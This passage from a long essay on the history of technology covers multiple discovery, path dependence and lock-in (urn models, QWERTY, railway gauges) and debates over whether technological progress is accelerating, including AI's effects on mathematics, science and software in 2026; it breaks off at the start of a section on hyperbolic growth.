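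Price had some evidence for a mean of one. Merton had counted 264 multiples, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. With a mean of one, the formula predicts 184 pairs and 61 triples for every thousand possible discoveries. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later collected 579 multiples, with 449 pairs and 104 triples. In a Poisson distribution, the ratio of triples to pairs is one third of the mean, so Simonton's counts suggest a mean of about 0.7. With that mean, people would miss half of all possible discoveries.

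No list of multiples can confirm the share of misses, because nobody can list the discoveries that no one made. The calculation also assumes that all discoveries are equally easy to find, which is surely wrong. The mean makes a large difference:

| Average number of discoverers | Nobody finds it | One finds it | Two or more find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
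| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% |

Lists of famous multiples probably come mostly from the bottom row. To measure how common multiples are in general, researchers have to start from all the work in a field. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects several attempts to do this. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said someone had beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5 percent. In structural biology, where researchers usually submit their results to a database before publication, 2.9 percent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. In the United States, only about 0.02 percent of successful patent applications involved a dispute between inventors who claimed the same invention.

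With a 2 to 3 percent chance each year that someone else will make a discovery, the chance that nobody else does so within twenty years is 54 to 67 percent. Important discoveries are more likely to be made by someone else because they attract more people. Papers on the proteins with several discoverers received an average of 26 citations in five years, against 17 for the others. Clancy illustrates the effect with a yearly chance of 10 percent for an important idea, which lowers the chance that it goes unfound for twenty years to 12 percent. Clancy concludes that the central discoveries would probably be made without their original discoverers, but that many minor ones might not be.

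This may also explain why, as Lemley reports, 90 to 98 percent of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors, not copiers. Companies sue over valuable patents, which have the most rivals. Discoveries are most likely to be missed when their importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them.

### Societies out of contact

War and politics have sometimes separated groups of scientists, which allows a more direct test. During the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. Clancy describes a study that compared the titles of papers from the two sides and found that the titles grew less alike each year until the war ended. The Cold War separation lasted much longer. As it was ending, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stumped by a problem for 20 years, asked a Soviet colleague about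 it and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on similar problems.

Some important results did appear on both sides of the Iron Curtain. One example in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) is the NP-completeness of satisfiability, a founding result in the theory of which problems are hard for computers. Stephen Cook proved it in Canada and Leonid Levin in the Soviet Union, both in the early 1970s.

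The peoples of the Americas and Eurasia separated before anyone farmed and stayed apart for more than 10,000 years, yet both developed farming, cities, writing and states. Barnett and colleagues, who argue that the future course of technology is already fixed, compare the Aztecs and the Spanish of 1519. Both had irrigated fields, street grids, currency, a monarch and officials who collected taxes. This is impressive evidence of convergence, because the Aztecs could not have copied any of it from Spain. But not everything in the comparison was invented independently. The concept of zero, for example, reached the Spanish from India through the Arab world.

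There are also few independent cases. Many ancient civilisations had writing, but people probably invented it from nothing only three or four times, in Mesopotamia, China, Mesoamerica and perhaps Egypt. Most other scripts descend from these or were inspired by them. Around 1821 a Cherokee silversmith named Sequoyah, who could not read English, completed a script for his own language. He worked out the script himself, but he got the idea from seeing that marks on paper could carry messages.

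The timing and order of inventions varied widely. States arose in Mesopotamia about 3,000 years before they did in Mesoamerica. People in Japan made pottery thousands of years before they farmed, while people in the Middle East farmed for about 2,000 years without it. The Incas ruled millions of people without writing as we usually understand it, and kept their records on knotted cords.

The wheel shows the limits of convergence. Mesoamerican craftsmen made small clay animals that rolled on wheels, so they understood the principle, but archaeologists have found no carts. Mesoamericans had no animals to pull carts, as horses had died out in the Americas thousands of years before. This is the usual explanation, but it is incomplete, because a wheelbarrow needs no animal. Even in Europe, the first clear evidence of wheelbarrows dates from around 1200, thousands of years after carts were in use.

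### Late inventions and what convergence supports

An invention can have several independent inventors and still arrive late. In 1800 the chemist Humphry Davy reported that nitrous oxide dulled pain and suggested that surgeons might use it, but they did not take up the idea for more than forty years. Crawford Long, a doctor in Georgia, operated on a patient under ether in 1842. Horace Wells, a dentist in Connecticut who did not know of Long's work, began to use nitrous oxide in 1844. Anyone compiling a list of simultaneous inventions would count these two as nearly simultaneous, and could easily overlook the four decades of surgery without anaesthetic that followed Davy's suggestion.

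In another piece quoted by (Roughly) Daily, Potter suggests that such waits may be common. His example is the maser, the forerunner of the laser. The science and technology it combined had existed for decades before the American physicist Charles Townes thought of putting them together in 1951. Two Soviet physicists, Nikolay Basov and Alexander Prokhorov, were developing the same idea at about the same time, so something else had probably changed, most likely that wartime radar research had taught many physicists to work with microwaves.

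Someone who believes that inventions appear once they are possible could therefore say that the maser only became possible after the war. But if we add missing conditions to the prerequisites whenever an invention turns out to be late, that belief becomes true by definition and can't be used to predict anything.

The evidence of multiples most strongly supports the view that an invention does not depend on a particular inventor. Without Hall, the world would still have had his aluminium process about two months later. Multiples are also a good reason to expect that somebody will eventually succeed when many people want an invention and are trying to make it.

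Simultaneous invention is a much weaker guide to when an invention will appear than to whether it will. The gap between Hall and Héroult shows how far the second inventor was behind the first, but not how long both would have taken if nobody had built dynamos or cared about aluminium. Rivals usually respond to the same needs and read the same literature, so a change in those circumstances could delay all of them.

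Convergence between inventors is weakest as evidence about the form a technology will take. Kilby and Noyce both had the idea of the integrated circuit at almost the same time, but no one could have predicted from this which design the industry would adopt. When several designs are workable, the choice between them may be path-dependent, meaning that early and possibly accidental events decide which one becomes standard.

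## Whether early choices decide which technology wins

Path dependence challenges the view that the economist Robert Heilbroner defended in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He believed that the steam-mill follows the hand-mill because it is the next stage on "one and only one grand avenue of advance", and that no society could reach nuclear power before it had passed through the age of electricity. This is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and that society adapts to it more than it steers it.

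Heilbroner cited multiple discovery and the absence of leaps, such as attempts to get power from the atom in 1700, as evidence. He explained the sequence by the limits of what people knew and what their workshops could make. Hero of Alexandria built a steam-driven toy in antiquity, but a useful engine needed large, accurate iron cylinders, and even James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to fit a piston to one.

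These constraints fix an order only where one technology needs another. Heilbroner put steam before hydroelectricity, but a hydroelectric plant contains no steam engine. The link is at best indirect, through the metalworking industry that steam power helped to build. The constraints also do not determine which design people will choose when several are feasible. Heilbroner cites the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan's count of 21 basically different means of flying as evidence that inventions arrive in clusters. But with that many options, even someone certain that people would fly could not have predicted which method they would use.

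Heilbroner conceded much of this. He thought incentives partly determine where technology advances. His example was the system of interchangeable parts, which failed to take root in France and England but succeeded in the United States, where labour was expensive and the government supported the system.

In 1990 the political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three claims that people call "technological determinism". The normative claim is that a society may judge everything by efficiency, so that its technology seems to run itself. A second claim is only that technologies have consequences nobody intended. The nomological claim is that the existing state of technology and the laws of nature allow only one future, whatever people want. Bimber argued that only the nomological claim should be called technological determinism. Path dependence is evidence against that claim, because it means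 that the same techniques can lead to different results.

### An urn with two colours

In a simple model of path dependence, an urn holds one red ball and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Each red draw makes red more likely next time, much as each new user of a technology may make it more attractive to others.

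The probability of any particular order of n draws with k reds is k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders, so the probability of getting k reds is 1/(n + 1), whatever k is. After 98 draws the urn holds 100 balls, and every number of reds from 1 to 99 is equally likely. The next ball can change the red share by less than one percentage point, and later balls change it even less. The share therefore settles at a random value between 0 and 1.

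Early draws have the most influence. If the first draw is red, the probability that red ends up filling more than half the urn rises from 50 to 75 percent. If the urn already holds 50 balls of each colour, one red draw raises that probability only to 54 percent.

This urn rarely ends with a single dominant colour. That would require stronger increasing returns, meaning that a lead brings a more than proportional advantage. Suppose the person draws two balls, putting each back after drawing it, and repeats this until the two match. The person then adds a ball of that colour. If red's share is x, the chance that the new ball is red is x²/(x² + (1 − x)²).

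| Red's current share | Chance of adding red, simple urn | Chance of adding red, matching pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% |

Any lead now tends to grow, and in the long run one colour's share approaches 100 percent, but nobody can tell at the start which colour it will be. According to *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025), three groups of researchers independently devised the general model, in which a colour's chance may depend on its share in any way.

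### Buyers with preferences of their own

People choosing a technology, unlike balls, have preferences. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1989) modelled a market in which equal numbers of people initially favour technology A and technology B. They arrive in random order and each chooses once. In an example from Puffert's *Path Dependence*, a buyer gets a benefit of 10 from the preferred technology or 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for each previous adopter of the one chosen.

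At first all buyers follow their own preferences, so A's lead rises or falls by one at random. Once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, its popularity outweighs the two-point difference in preference. From then on even buyers who favour B choose A, and the market is locked in. The same happens if B gets that far ahead.

If A leads by d adopters before lock-in, its probability of winning is (21 + d)/42, so a lead of seven gives it a two-thirds chance. Lock-in takes 441 buyers on average. At that point the winner would have 231 adopters and the loser 210, so the market would look nearly even although its outcome was already settled.

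The result depends on increasing returns. Arthur contrasts these with diminishing returns in an earlier version of the model, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Returns diminish when, for example, hydroelectric power becomes more expensive because the best dam sites are taken. Buyers then turn to whichever technology has fallen behind, and the market shares approach half each.

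Lock-in can also leave later buyers worse off. In another of Arthur's examples, every buyer initially gets a payoff of 10 from technology A or 4 from B. Each adoption of A raises its payoff by 0.1, and each adoption of B raises its payoff by 0.3. Every buyer chooses A because its payoff is higher when they arrive. After 90 adoptions, A gives the next buyer 19, but B would have given 31 if the earlier buyers had chosen it.

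The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1995 that somebody could profit by preventing this. With these numbers, a company that owned B could subsidise the first 20 buyers, at a total cost of 63, after which B could compete without help. The company could raise the price later. But this works only if a company owns B and knows in advance how much it will improve. Puffert argues that real cases of path dependence typically involve imperfect foresight. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) cites a 2009 laboratory experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan that found no lock-in to an inferior product. But the participants knew what each option paid, which early buyers of a new technology usually don't.

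### Keyboards and railways

The best-known test of these ideas is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) recounts that Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged his typewriter's keys because the metal typebars jammed when struck in quick succession. Remington began making the machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s the United States still had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals were finding ways to avoid the jamming. Some offered a keyboard with the letters DHIATENSOR in the home row, enough to spell over 70 percent of English words.

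In David's account, QWERTY became the standard because of touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and which teachers taught on Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same keyboard. Manufacturers could change a keyboard far more cheaply than typists could retrain, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY too. David thought the industry had settled on the "wrong system". He cited U.S. Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which the gains from a keyboard patented by August Dvorak repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days.

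Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. They made their case again in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). The Navy had compared 14 typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard with 18 who received more training on QWERTY, but it measured the two groups differently. It used the average of the QWERTY typists' first four tests as their starting speed, which alone cut their measured improvement by almost half. Dvorak reportedly ran the experiment. In a 1956 government study, ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on Dvorak's keyboard. After that they improved more slowly than ten typists of similar skill who practised on QWERTY.

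This is good evidence that retraining typists did not pay, but weaker evidence about which keyboard would suit a beginner. Puffert cites an estimate by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman that QWERTY is about 10 percent less efficient than the alternatives. Puffert also notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's claim about who taught touch typing. They did show that typists on rival machines won speed contests, which refutes the popular story that a single contest in 1888 made QWERTY the standard, but David's explanation does not depend on that story.

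Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argue that QWERTY's layout was deliberate. Neighbouring typebars were the most likely to jam, so Sholes gave them letters that rarely occur together in English. In Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of about 145,000 words, letters with neighbouring typebars occur together only 146 times with QWERTY, compared with 2,358 times with Dvorak's arrangement.

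QWERTY was therefore a sensible choice for the first machine. Computers have no typebars, though, so this can't explain why people still use the layout. Galbraith and Kay suggest that QWERTY lets typists alternate hands often, but they tested this on only ten common pairs of letters and five common triples. David's explanation of its survival is still plausible even if he was wrong to call the keyboard inferior.

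Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is clearer evidence because different regions made different choices. George Stephenson used 4 feet 8½ inches because he had worked with that gauge on a coal tramway near Newcastle. His rivals for the contract to build the Liverpool and Manchester Railway proposed 5 feet 6 inches. New lines nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they connected to, and over half the world's railways now use Stephenson's. According to Puffert, many engineers would prefer a broader gauge if they could start again, but don't think conversion is worth the cost. Some lines are narrow because they run through mountains, where narrow track can turn more sharply, but that doesn't explain why the gauge still changes between France and Spain.

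### Bicycles and power grids

In 1984 the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argued that different groups may disagree about what a machine is for. Their approach is known as the social construction of technology, and their main example was the bicycle. On the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, the pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a larger wheel took the rider further with each turn. Athletic young men saw the machine as fast and daring, while many other people thought it was likely to throw them over the handlebars.

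The air-filled tyre, introduced in 1888, also meant different things to different people. Its inventor, John Boyd Dunlop, wanted to reduce vibration. Vibration did not much bother racing cyclists, who mocked the tyre until riders began to win races with it. They then adopted it for speed. By the late 1890s the low-wheeled "safety bicycle", with a chain and air-filled tyres, had replaced the high-wheeler.

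*Critical Constructivism* credits work of this kind with undermining the belief that technology follows a single path based on strict scientific principles. The bicycle supports that conclusion only in part. A chain and gears let a small wheel go as fast as a large one, so once makers had good chains, the high wheel lost its main advantage everywhere. Disagreements between groups probably affected how long the change took and which problems inventors worked on. People also influenced the design later, when the sport's governing body barred recumbent bicycles in 1934, a year after a cyclist lying back on one broke the record for distance covered in an hour.

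The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied the growth of electric power, thought that people can influence a technological system most easily while it is young. As it grows, it gains what he called momentum from the money invested in it, the staff trained to run it and the organisations that depend on it. His essay on momentum appeared in Smith's *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994). Momentum makes a mature system look as if it runs itself, although people built it and still maintain it.

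In Japan, for example, a Tokyo company bought German generators in the 1890s that ran at 50 cycles a second, while an Osaka company bought American ones that ran at 60. A few managers could have agreed on a common frequency then. When an earthquake and tsunami shut down power stations in the east in 2011, the east and west still used different frequencies. The west could send only about one gigawatt to the east, and Tokyo's power company resorted to rolling blackouts.

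An established system can still change if someone gains control of enough of it. British railways used small, old-fashioned coal wagons until the middle of the 20th century, although Puffert cites an estimate that modern wagons and equipment would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent. Coal mines owned many of the wagons, and the railways would have saved little until they had replaced a large share of them. After the Second World War the government nationalised both the railways and the mines, and the small wagons soon disappeared.

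### How prices and policy steer research

Early accidents matter less if people can deliberately change which designs researchers work on. In the economist Daron Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change, companies do research where they expect the most profit. A scarce input's high price makes it profitable to invent ways to use it better, while an abundant input offers a larger market for inventions that work with it. When users can easily replace one input with the other, the larger market tends to matter more, and research favours the input that is already abundant.

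Researchers also build on earlier work, so a technology with a long lead attracts still more research. In 2012 Acemoglu and three colleagues applied this idea to clean and dirty energy. They found that if clean energy can replace dirty energy easily enough, taxes and research subsidies may be needed only temporarily, because companies will keep improving clean technology for profit once it has caught up.

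In 2016 Philippe Aghion and colleagues tested the theory with car patents from 80 countries. They counted patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents for the internal combustion engine as dirty. Because companies sell in different countries, they face different fuel prices, so the researchers could compare companies within the same industry. When fuel prices were 10 percent higher, companies filed roughly 10 percent more clean patents and 6 percent fewer dirty ones.

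At those rates, a company that would have filed 20 clean patents and 100 dirty ones files 22 clean and 94 dirty. Aghion and colleagues also found that companies with a history of dirty patents tended to produce more of them, so a modest change in price may take a long time to overcome an established lead. Patents are an imperfect measure, since many never lead to a product, but the results are good evidence that policy can change the direction of research. Differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones, depends on policy being able to do this.

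### Design, timing and basic capability

The strongest evidence that early choices shape technology comes from differences in design. Railway gauges and grid frequencies have differed between neighbouring regions for more than a century, although the physics is the same in both. Early choices matter most when users need compatible equipment and the options perform about equally well, so choosing the worse one often does little harm.

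Puffert describes Robin Cowan's argument that the dominant type of nuclear reactor, the light-water reactor, began as a power source for submarines. During the Cold War, its backers rushed it into civilian use to show that nuclear technology had peaceful purposes. The experience engineers gained with it then made it the rational choice for new plants. Cowan thinks other designs might have turned out better with as much development, but nobody can be sure because they never received it.

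Reasonable evidence suggests that timing is contingent too. The car patents show that prices affect how much work goes into each technology, which presumably affects when it is ready. More than a third of the cars made in the United States in 1900 were electric. Petrol cars soon displaced them, and electric cars did not return in large numbers until the 21st century. By 2024 they made up more than a fifth of new car sales worldwide, counting plug-in hybrids. It is hard to know how much sooner they could have returned, because the batteries of 1900 were poor and lithium-ion batteries reached the market only in 1991.

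None of these cases shows that an early choice can permanently deprive people of a basic capability. People can type on any of these keyboards, and railways can run on any of these gauges. Motor transport would probably have arrived even if steam or electric cars had won. Heilbroner's broad sequence could therefore be right, even though he was wrong to describe it as a single avenue. But people wanted these capabilities and had several ways to get them, so the cases are weak evidence about a capability that only a few organisations could afford to develop. The political scientist Allan Dafoe argues that competition between states may leave governments little freedom to do without even that kind of capability.

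## Whether technological change is speeding up

People who agree that a technology was bound to arrive may still disagree about how fast technology as a whole is advancing. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that progress has been speeding up since the first tools, and that biological evolution also accelerated before then. Other researchers, also citing data, think progress is slowing down.

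### The law of accelerating returns

According to Kurzweil's law, the rate of progress rises exponentially because each generation of technology helps create the next. The growth rate itself also rises, because people put more resources into improving a technology as it becomes more useful. Any particular method follows an S-curve, levelling off as it reaches its limits, but a new method then takes over and overall growth continues.

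Kurzweil thought the overall rate of progress was doubling about every ten years. At that pace, the 21st century would contain about 15,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He put the figure at 20,000 because he expected the doubling time to shrink too. Nobody can check either figure, since progress as a whole has no agreed unit.

Computing power can be measured, and Kurzweil plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, after inflation, for 49 calculators and computers from across the 20th century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Over the same period, engineers moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and finally integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation by Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles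 about every two years, describes only integrated circuits.

Kurzweil also offered a simple model. Let W be knowledge of how to build computers, and suppose that computing power per dollar is proportional to W. If people spend a constant amount on computing, and computing adds to knowledge in proportion to its power, W grows exponentially. If spending also grows, at a rate r, then

dW/dt = k·e^(rt)·W.

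The percentage growth rate of W is now k·e^(rt), which rises exponentially. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth. It is eventually faster than any ordinary exponential growth, but W remains finite at every date. The model assumes that a given amount of computation always adds the same amount to knowledge. If discoveries become harder as knowledge grows, the acceleration may disappear.

His forecasts allow a partial test. He estimated that a human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second and expected supercomputers to match that by 2010, which they did around 2012. He expected $1,000 to buy the same power around 2023. A top consumer graphics card then cost about $1,600, a little under $1,000 in 2001 money, but it was more than ten times too slow, even at the low precision that neural networks use. Computing had continued to get cheaper very quickly, but the doubling time had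 not kept shrinking as his formula required.

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, objects that a chain of S-curves is itself part of a larger S-curve, which must also level off. His claim is hard to test in advance, because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. When growth has reached 13 percent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 15 percent above the S-curve. Modis expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to rise less than eightfold from its level in 2012, when the largest had about 3 billion. By 2023 Apple was selling one with 92 billion, so although a ceiling surely exists, he placed it much too low.

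### The chart of milestones

Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) extends the argument to all of history with a chart of major events, from the origin of life to the computer, in which the gaps between events get steadily shorter. Modis, who had collected the data, thinks they are too weak for this purpose. Only one of his timelines, the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", came with dates for the whole period from the Big Bang to the 20th century. Another consisted of Modis's own guesses, and a third was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Kurzweil counted 15 independent sources, but Modis (2006) points out in *The Singularity Myth* that one of them was an average of 13 others.

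Modis also suggests that memory alone could produce the pattern, because people recall more events from the recent past. Someone might list one important event from the last 10 years, one from the 90 years before that and one from the 900 years before that. The gaps between events would get much shorter toward the present, even if important events had always been equally common. This would happen whenever the list was written.

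In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil answered a similar charge from the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who had asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit his curves. Kurzweil replied that the trends become clearer as he adds points, and that no calculating device from 1901 offers better value than one from 2001. This is a good defence of the computing chart, because anyone can add a machine and measure its speed, but not of the chart of milestones, because nobody can measure whether the printing press was as important as the first cities.

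The same data support opposite forecasts. The exponential curve Modis fitted to his milestones predicted new ones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, and one every six days by 2022. A bell-shaped curve fitted the past about equally well but put the next milestone in 2033. In a later update in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reports that none of the milestones the exponential predicted has appeared.

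*The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) uses a new list of 14 milestones, ending with AI in 2023, and concludes that change is now near its peak. Modis estimates the change each milestone brings by dividing a constant by the number of years until the next one. The Internet, which he dates to 1995, scores 1/28, or 0.036, close to the maximum of his fitted curve. Whether to include the smartphone is disputable, but adding it in 2007 would raise the Internet's score to 1/12, or 0.083, more than twice that maximum, and change would appear to be climbing steeply instead of nearing a peak.

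Other ways of counting put the peak even earlier. According to Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, the physicist Jonathan Huebner thinks the rate of innovation peaked in 1873 or 1916, depending on the measure. Huebner divided the number of innovations by population, so the total number could still have risen after the peak.

### Forecasting rules tested on 62 technologies

A better approach is to collect many technologies with a common measure and test forecasts on all of them. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) did this with the cost of 62 products, including aluminium, beer, transistors and solar panels, using between 10 and 39 years of data for each. They compared six forecasting rules by fitting each one to the data up to a past date and checking its forecasts against later costs.

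The two most important rules were a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, and Wright's rule, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. The engineer Theodore Wright proposed his rule in 1936 after studying the cost of aeroplanes. Wright's rule gave the best forecasts, but Moore's was close behind.

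Wright's and Moore's rules performed alike because production usually grew exponentially. Suppose that total production doubles every three years and cost falls by 20 percent over the same period. We can attribute the fall to the passing of time or to the doubling of production, and the data will fit both. The rules' predictions differ only if the growth rate of production changes. If production began to double every 18 months, cost would fall twice as fast under Wright's rule but at the same rate as before under Moore's. Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to decide between the rules. Slowing a technology by making less of it would slow the fall in its cost if Wright's rule is correct, but not if Moore's is.

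Cost forecasts became less accurate over longer periods. Nagy and colleagues measured the error as the logarithm of the ratio between forecast and actual cost, and found that the square root of this error typically grew by about 2.5 percent a year. For home solar power, they forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The likely error was thus a factor of two after about a decade and five or more after two decades.

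These results count against acceleration for most technologies. Costs tended to fall at a roughly constant percentage rate. Computers improved faster than beer, but both followed the same kind of curve. Nagy and colleagues note one exception that favours Kurzweil. The rate of improvement in information technology has risen over longer periods than most of their data cover. The sample also includes only products with at least ten years of records, so it probably leaves out many that failed.

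### More researchers for the same growth

Steady improvement may still require more and more work. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, used the equation

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

If growth stays constant while the number of researchers rises, research productivity falls. Chip density has grown by about 35 percent a year for half a century, but doubling it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity for chips therefore fell by about 6.8 percent a year, so the industry had to double its research effort every decade to maintain the same growth rate.

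In an earlier version of the paper, Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in other fields. Research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart disease. It fell in more than 85 percent of the companies they studied. In the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

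These results depend on counting progress in percentages. Chip density rose more than a millionfold between 1971 and 2014 while research effort rose 18-fold, so each researcher was adding far more transistors at the end than at the beginning. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage, and they acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

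In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues challenge the inference from slowing growth that ideas are getting harder to find. Using 45 years of data on American companies, they found that the average number of patents per unit of research spending had increased. The link between a company's patents and its productivity growth had stayed fairly steady, while the part of growth that patents did not account for had declined.

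More patents might just mean more trivial ones. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* describes how Fort and colleagues checked this by counting "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Companies produced three times as many of these per research dollar as in 1977. The article attributes slow growth to markets instead, citing evidence that less productive companies have gained market share at the expense of more productive ones, for reasons nobody yet knows.

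Companies may be patenting a larger share of their inventions than they used to, because American courts made patents easier to defend in the 1980s and software became easier to patent in the 1990s. Researchers may also be producing as many inventions per dollar as ever, while each invention adds a smaller percentage to a much larger base. In that case, Bloom and colleagues' findings about growth and Fort and colleagues' findings about inventions would both be correct.

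### American productivity and disruptive papers

The economist Robert Gordon argued in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the great acceleration is over. Output per hour in the United States grew by about 2.8 percent a year between 1920 and 1970, but by only 1.6 percent a year between 1970 and 2014. Gordon thinks electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water brought changes to daily life that can happen only once. Computers sped up productivity growth again between 1996 and 2004, but he considers that revival temporary.

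Some economists reply that the statistics miss the value of free services such as search engines and online maps. In 2017 Chad Syverson found that estimates of this value were far too small to account for the output lost to the slowdown after 2004. A better reply is that new technologies take time to raise productivity. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors did not supply half the power in American factories until around 1920, partly because owners had to redesign their buildings to benefit from them. Slow growth today is therefore weak evidence about what recent inventions will eventually do, though it is no reason to expect a boom either.

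In 2023, Michael Park and colleagues reported a different kind of slowdown, using 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million patents. Their index measures whether a work displaces what came before it. A later paper scores +1 if it cites the work but none of the work's own references, −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only the references. The average of these scores is the work's disruptiveness. For papers, average disruptiveness fell by more than 90 percent between 1945 and 2010.

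In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues traced the decline to errors in the data. If a database is missing a paper's list of references, it can't count later papers that cite them, so the paper gets a perfect score of 1 as long as it is cited. Such gaps are more common in older records. Suppose that 10 percent of old papers have missing references and every other paper scores 0, so the average is 0.1. If better record-keeping cuts the gaps to 1 percent, the average falls by 90 percent although science has not changed. Holst and colleagues also found that a plotting mistake had hidden these perfect scores.

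Park's team replied in 2025 that a significant decline remains after removing the papers without references. They may be right, but the original figure of more than 90 percent is no longer reliable. Reference lists have also grown longer, which lowers the score because a later paper is more likely to cite something on them. The index is much weaker evidence of slowing than the number of researchers needed to improve a chip.

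### Inputs, capabilities and effects

People who disagree about acceleration are often measuring different stages of the same process. Inputs are what people spend on research, capabilities are what the resulting technology can do, and economic effects are what people gain from using it. For the United States and its chips, the long-run figures are:

| What is measured | Growth per year | Doubling time |
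|---|---|---|
| Research effort on chips | about 7% | 10 years |
| Chip density | about 35% | 2 years |
| Output per person, whole economy | about 2% | 35 years |

All three figures can be correct. Chips are only one part of the economy, and faster chips do little to speed up many people's work, such as nursing or building houses. People may therefore conclude that change is explosive or that it is continuing at its usual pace, depending on whether they cite the middle or the bottom row.

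AI sharpened the contrast in 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The results are strong evidence that capability in mathematics is accelerating, since people had tried for years to solve many of these problems.

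A major theorem may have little immediate practical effect, however. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026), Alman and Vassilevska Williams presented a proof, found by an internal Anthropic model, that overturned a standard assumption about how long it takes to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Researchers had thought the number of steps for a list of n numbers grew as n², and the new method lowers the exponent to 1.9992. For a billion numbers, that change alone saves less than 2 percent of the steps.

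AI can help scientists produce hypotheses faster than they can test them. Codreanu and colleagues (September 2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. The researchers, from Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), concluded that the bottleneck had moved to later stages such as testing and checking. The survey relies on scientists' own estimates of the time they save, but those who report a growing backlog have little obvious reason to exaggerate it.

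Software shows a similar gap. As MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match. Some of the extra code may have been of little use, but bottlenecks alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose coding takes 36 percent of the work behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. The total work falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or 77 percent of what it was, so the same people can make 30 percent more releases. Even if coding took no time at all, they could make only 56 percent more.

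The dispute about ideas affects what we should expect next. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that if Bloom and colleagues are right, a large supply of AI researchers is what the economy needs. If the obstacle lies in markets, as Asterisk argues, many of their inventions will go unused until someone adopts them. The limit of 56 percent holds only while people do the remaining work at the old speed. It would rise if AI also learned to test, distribute and maintain the software, and the increase would matter most if the software were AI itself.

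## Population and output growing toward an infinite value

Unlike Kurzweil's double exponential growth, hyperbolic growth reaches infinity on a date that can be calculated. Researchers have fitted hyperbolic curves to the history of world population and the world economy, and one of the dates they calculated for reaching infinity has passed.

### How a formula reaches infinity

Suppose a quantity A grows at the rate

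dA/dt = k·A^r.

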